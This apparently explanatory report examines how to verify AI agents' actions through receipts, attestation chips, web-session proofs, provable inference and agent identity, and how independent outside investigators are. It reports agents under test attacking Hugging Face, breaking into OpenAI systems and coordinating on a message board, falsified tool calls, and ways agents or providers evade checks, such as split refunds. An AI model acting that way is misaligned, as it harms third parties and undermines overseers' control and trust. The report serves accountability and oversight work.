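The evidence is only as independent as its sources. A doctor's licence comes from an authority that the hospital doesn't control. The shop, however, would probably run the approval server, the warehouse system and the hub itself, so all three signatures would come from one company. The arrangement would still protect the shop from its own agent, but the authority would have to trust the shop for most of the evidence.

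The hub also governs only the actions on its list, and it can't tell whether the agent's request matches what its user wanted. An agent could reach a bad result through permitted steps, such as several refunds of just under €100. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept and expects the delay and engineering work to be worthwhile for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones. A threshold like the shop's €100 is a sensible way to separate the two.

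### Chips that sign what they run

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or change. They can also give an outsider evidence of which program is running there. This is called remote attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a private signing key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When a program loads, the chip computes a hash of its code, known as a measurement.
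3. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the number together.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of a program that it has already inspected.

The random number shows that the answer is not a copy of an old one. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, a 2026 paper on one such system, tests the idea on ordinary encrypted connections between a protected server and clients running Linux, Windows and macOS.

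If the shop ran its recording software this way, the authority could confirm that it was the published version and not one changed to skip large refunds. This improves on a log that the shop merely signs. It also takes much less computation than a mathematical proof, because the chip runs the program once, in the ordinary way.

But the measurement covers only the program, not its input. If the recorder receives a false payment record, the chip signs the same measurement as it would for a true one. Faulty software also passes attestation. The coding harness SWE-agent failed to save some of its model's tool calls because of how its developers wrote it, and attestation would only have confirmed that this version was in use. Nor does the measurement rule out a second agent on another machine with no recorder. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly write in *AI Identity* that credentials for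 running software authenticate "the container and not the content".

A recorder provides stronger evidence if it connects directly to the payment provider and checks the provider's certificate itself. The authority then has evidence about both the program and the source of its data, though it still has to trust the provider's figures.

Everyone who relies on attestation must also trust the chip's maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says this means trusting the maker's master keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to leaks through channels such as timing. Researchers have published successful attacks on several kinds of protected hardware, and an operator who wanted to try one would have physical access to the machine.

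### Proofs about a web session

When a browser opens a secure page, it and the website agree on a secret key and use it to protect everything they exchange. Because both hold the same key, the user could have made up a saved copy of the exchange, so the copy proves nothing to anyone else.

TLSNotary and DECO solve this by bringing in a third party. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies the method to AI agents, with these steps:

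1. The agent's side and a notary jointly open the connection. Each has only part of the key, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. They exchange data with the website. Only the agent's side can read it.
3. The notary signs a short commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The agent's side later reveals the parts it chooses. Anyone can check them against the notary's signature and the website's public key.

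The result shows that a particular website sent particular data in that session. The website doesn't have to cooperate or install anything, which is a great advantage over Sello. Every session takes extra computing and network traffic, because two parties have to do together what a browser normally does alone. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, both methods have moved beyond research. The oracle company Chainlink has built DECO into a product, and TLSNotary comes from the Ethereum Foundation.

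The verifier has to trust that the notary did not conspire with the party making the proof, because together they hold the entire key. The website can also be wrong. And the agent's side decides which sessions to prove and which parts to reveal, so the shop could prove its three small refunds and omit the fourth.

The authority could deal with that last problem by requiring a proof of the payment provider's complete list of refunds for that Monday, with only customers' names hidden. The €400 would then appear in the list. This could be useful when a provider is in another country and slow to answer foreign officials. If the provider does answer, sending it a letter is simpler.

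### Proofs that a particular model wrote the reply

An operator that rents a model can't tell from the text which model produced it. The provider might have switched to a cheaper one, or an intruder might have altered the replies. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this. The provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Each reply comes with a cryptographic proof that a model with those weights produced it. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning the operator can check it without learning anything about the weights.

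These proofs used to be much slower. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the one previous attempt with this model took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds for the same number. Later in November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a rival system. The FlashProve figures below are mostly from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

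| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
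| Time to check on one processor core | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two teams' cost multiples aren't directly comparable, because each team measured against a different way of running the model. Solberg prices a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. That is trivial beside a €400 refund but would add up if the shop wanted a proof for every chat message. Agents' transcripts can also run to millions of tokens, far more than either team has tested.

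The two systems differ in how much of a reply they check. Solberg says FlashProve's default setting checks only one token, the model's top choice for what comes next, and accepts a reply that somebody has cut short as a complete one. Sable covers every token, the random choices between likely tokens, and the point where the reply stops. Solberg is describing a competitor, but concedes that FlashProve has smaller proofs, hides the weights, and uses a protocol that a computer has checked. Anthropic cautions that its paper, the checked protocol, and the program people run might not match exactly.

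Both systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which differs slightly from what companies normally run. The most likely next token in Sable's version matches the original's 86.3% of the time. A provider would therefore have to switch to this version, and accept slightly different behaviour, before it could prove anything. Song's FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the ordinary computation, but under its default settings a provider could skip almost half of the work in every reply and still pass. It is also slow so far, taking 450 seconds of GPU time in one test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

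For the shoe shop, such a proof could help establish the cause by settling whether the model asked for the €400 refund or the shop's software inserted the request. It wouldn't show whether the money moved, or whether the software gave the model accurate information about earlier tool calls. Song explicitly leaves the truth of outside tools' outputs out of scope. The proofs are better suited to another use that Constantin mentions, letting a regulator check that a provider's chips are running only approved models.

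### Whose agent was it?

The payment provider can identify the shop because the shop has an account, but a public website often can't tell who sent an agent. Its receipt would then record the visit without identifying the sender.

Web Bot Auth is the most advanced attempt to fix this. The company behind an agent publishes a public key at a fixed place on its own web domain, and the agent signs each web request with the matching private key (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, so it no longer has to rely on the name the visitor gives, which anyone can fake.

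Few agents sign their requests yet. Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 agents in their index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, did so at the end of 2025. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Meta's Muse agent began signing only a small share of its requests around 12 October 2026, and Meta did not announce the change. Work on standards for signing requests is further along than work on standards for agents' logs. By September 2026, an IETF working group had its own draft on signing automated traffic. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for websites to set terms for agents, cites that draft.

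Companies often identify their own agents poorly too. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If three agents share a key, even a perfect receipt from the counterparty can't show which one acted. Otsuka and colleagues also found no standard that can trace a task through a chain of agents that delegate to one another.

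A signature typically identifies the company that provides the agent, which may serve millions of people. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) says that websites see this company but not the user behind the agent. If one user misbehaves, a site may have to block the agent for everyone. One solution is a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one account without revealing the person's name. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that sites can now use such a code to act against a single account.

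A code that stays the same raises a privacy problem, because it lets a website build a history of one person's visits, and several websites that received the same code could combine their histories. A different code for each website would prevent most of that. Customers could still be held accountable without every website recognising them, because an investigator could ask the agent's provider which account a code belonged to.

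Another limitation is that the new systems will show a website who sent a request but not whether to grant it. Reyzelman (2026) raises this objection in *Intent, Not Identity*, and it is true. The shop's agent would have signed its €400 request correctly. But an investigator who arrives months later mostly needs to know who sent the request.

Agents that carry no identifier are harder to recognise. Some work inside a customer's own browser, and *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) warns public services that these may be indistinguishable from the customer. A site that tried to turn away every unsigned agent would still let them in. Researchers are trying to recognise agents by their technical traces and behaviour instead, as in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026). Such a fingerprint may suggest which product made a visit, but it is weaker evidence than a signature because the agent's maker never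 vouched for it and an update to the agent could change it.

Loosemore advises limiting the action whether or not the service can identify the agent, with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. The payment provider could set a cap for the shoe shop now. If it had refused any refund above €100 made with the agent's credential, and required a manager's login for larger ones, the agent could not have paid out the €400 in a single refund.

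## How independent are outside investigators and auditors?

Receipts and chips produce records, but someone has to examine them and report the findings. Few people will fully believe a company that investigates its own agents, so companies and regulators bring in outsiders. These outsiders usually need the company's data, and may also need its money and its permission to publish.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

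The best evidence on how money affects auditors comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for about half of 473 industrial plants in 2009 and 2010.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. The rules limited auditors to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator ban those who filed false reports. But plants paid only about $480 on average for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would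 have cost roughly $800, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
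- **Incentive pay.** In the second year, the fee ranged from $700 for the least accurate auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported particle levels in chimney smoke above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, but the colleges found levels above it at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false reading is less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

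Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules this fell to about 5%.

In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants reduced their water pollution. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit.

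Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported differently under each, so the improvement can't just be the result of more honest firms joining the new scheme.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants under the new rules got all the changes together. The sample was too small to test each one separately. There is some evidence that incentive pay mattered, since reported pollution under the new rules jumped just as the bonuses began. But the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses began, so something else that changed between the two years could explain the jump.

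The changes probably also depend on each other. A fixed fee does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and even a randomly assigned auditor may take a bribe if there is no risk of a repeat check.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network the four researchers belong to. Software now picks the auditor, so officials can't influence the choice either.

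A consumer authority could run a similar scheme for businesses like the shoe shop. Shops would pay a fixed fee into a pool, the authority would assign auditors at random, and a second auditor would recheck one shop in five. Rechecking would be easier than in Gujarat, because pollution changes from day to day, while a second auditor could read the same transcripts as the first. Random assignment would be harder for the developers of the most powerful models, because few organisations can investigate them, whereas Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms to draw from.

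### What OpenAI let its investigators see

METR and Redwood Research took no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. They still depended on OpenAI, which controlled nearly everything they could see.

Three people did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data they received came from 7 July or later. The period left out the agents' earlier use of message boards in training and the days after 13 July when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's reason for ending it on 13 July was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day.

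METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. METR writes that six closely resemble questions from its earlier list for such investigations, and that OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreed questions left out three topics on METR's list: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope.

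According to The Decoder, METR set out in late July the access that a full investigation would need. The investigators got only part of that access.

| What METR wanted | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents, but not the research model behind the rest |
| Complete transcripts | A selection at first, and eventually most of the relevant activity |
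| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said it had shut down the research model after the attack, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't test how the model would behave in a similar situation.

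The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. The visit was originally planned for two days and began with about 80 transcripts. They received more on request, but the full copy of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day.

On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data. They also offered to go ahead with what they had, as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting everything would take much longer. After the investigators' second visit, OpenAI's own check confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing from the investigators' transcripts. OpenAI then supplied the much larger set for a third visit.

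Both sides acted well in this episode. The investigators measured how incomplete their data was, and OpenAI responded by expanding the data instead of publishing with a caveat, though nothing required it to do so.

### No fee, but $400,000 in computing credit

METR's policy is not to accept payment from a company for an independent assessment. This avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat, where the plant paid the auditor. But METR did accept about $400,000 in computing credit, which paid for the analysis of the transcripts.

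The credit wasn't income for METR, but the investigation depended on it. The investigators also needed OpenAI to raise their rate limit on its models, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. An investigator with its own budget could at least have had another company's model check the work of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

Future access may matter more to METR than money. A pollution auditor in Gujarat wanted the plant it audited to hire it again. METR likewise needs companies to keep inviting it, because it has no legal power to demand anything from them.

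METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that during the investigation it was aware its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its claims and conclusions.

### Who decided what to publish

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. METR could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report did not describe, and it said there were no such removals.

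The redactions still limit what readers can check. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and details of the machine resets that had erased parts of the transcripts.

OpenAI reviewed several drafts of METR's report over more than three weeks. Its comments extended to structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. OpenAI also drew on the investigation for its own report, which METR did not see before the two reports came out together on 26 August.

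### Was the investigation independent?

Critics complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that OpenAI had broad editorial control. If OpenAI disliked the findings, it could limit the investigators' access or decline to invite anyone next time. Some praised the investigators' work and blamed only OpenAI, which they accused of taking credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one.

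METR replies in its report that early outside access is very valuable and that it doesn't want to discourage companies from sharing information voluntarily. It calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". Without this access, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what the agents were thinking.

METR doesn't seem to have softened its main findings, since its report contains plenty that is embarrassing for OpenAI, including falsified tool calls in the company's own transcripts. The restrictions on the investigation's scope were a bigger problem. METR wasn't allowed to investigate why OpenAI's training produced agents that behaved this way, or what they did after 13 July, and nobody else outside OpenAI has examined these questions.

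METR's argument about deterring invitations is reasonable as long as investigations are voluntary. It is also a good argument for making them compulsory, since an investigator with a legal right to enter doesn't need to be invited back.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI did. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally.

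A team of six METR employees uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. But Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes.

Two METR assessments of Anthropic show how much the terms can vary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report on the dangers of its models, under terms agreed before the announcement. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

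| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The internal version of Anthropic's report | Extensive non-public data |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the text in October but removed far more in November, probably because the investigators had seen much more. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, but readers can't check whether it justifies each redaction.

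METR could at least publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on evidence it couldn't show. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but, contrary to the company, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

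Even an investigator with access and freedom to publish can face objections about its independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

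These ties exist partly because few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them know each other. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

### How the United States investigates air accidents

The NTSB, the independent agency that collects flight recorders after a crash, doesn't need the airline's permission to investigate. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take custody of the wreckage, inspect a company's records, test parts and issue subpoenas. Congress funds the agency, so the airline neither chooses nor pays the investigator.

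The NTSB still needs the manufacturer's help, because the company that built an aircraft knows it best. It gets this help through its "party system". The NTSB can invite companies and unions to join an investigation if their staff, products or operations were involved and they can offer technical expertise. Their engineers help collect the facts under the direction of an NTSB investigator.

The NTSB's rules are meant to limit the conflict of interest. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers. They may propose conclusions, but the NTSB does its own analysis and decides the probable cause. Parties also can't release information about the investigation without permission. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed non-public details of the Alaska Airlines door panel case with reporters.

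OpenAI decided what the investigators could release, whereas air accident investigators have that power over the company involved while they work.

The NTSB's party system isn't perfectly neutral. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits has a reason to steer investigators towards the pilots or the airline, and the victims' families have no engineers of their own in the investigation. Having several parties helps, because an airline or a pilots' union has good reason to object if the manufacturer's engineers leave something out. Federal law also bars the NTSB's report from being used as evidence in a damages suit, which may make companies more willing to cooperate.

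A similar system for AI could have given Hugging Face a formal part in the investigation. Its engineers had their own logs of the attack and no reason to protect OpenAI. They could have used those logs to challenge METR's questions and OpenAI's data.

### What companies and governments are building for AI

None of the current plans for AI combines all the features of the Gujarat scheme or the NTSB.

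| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators invited by companies | The company | Varies; METR takes no fee |
| Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| European Commission evaluations | The Commission | Presumably the Commission |
| Compulsory investigations modelled on the NTSB | A public agency | The public |
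| Whistleblowing | Nobody; an employee decides to speak | The employer pays the employee's salary |

The companies that signed the White House's accord in September promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. A company that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, though Anthropic's choice was arguably demanding.

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Because the duty falls on the developer, each one will probably hire its own auditor unless the state adds rules on how auditors are assigned and paid. That would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could improve it cheaply by paying a second team to recheck a sample of the auditors' work. It could also pay auditors from a common fund, but assigning them at random will have to wait until there are more qualified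 firms.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The experts work for the Commission, so the developer can't dismiss them or edit their findings. But the dispute over whether the Act covers internal testing affects this power too.

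METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Some critics of the OpenAI investigation go further and want laws that force companies to accept outside investigators after any incident above a set severity. If lawmakers followed the NTSB model, a public agency would choose and pay the investigators, and it would need its own computing budget.

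Whistleblowers can reveal things that an auditor would not think to ask for. California's SB 53 bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing employees who report dangers to the authorities or their managers, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

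An OpenAI engineer who had reported the agents' message board in May might not have met that standard, because the board was alarming but did not clearly threaten dozens of lives. California's law also protects only employees, so it would probably not cover METR's staff inside Anthropic. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader and covers contractors.
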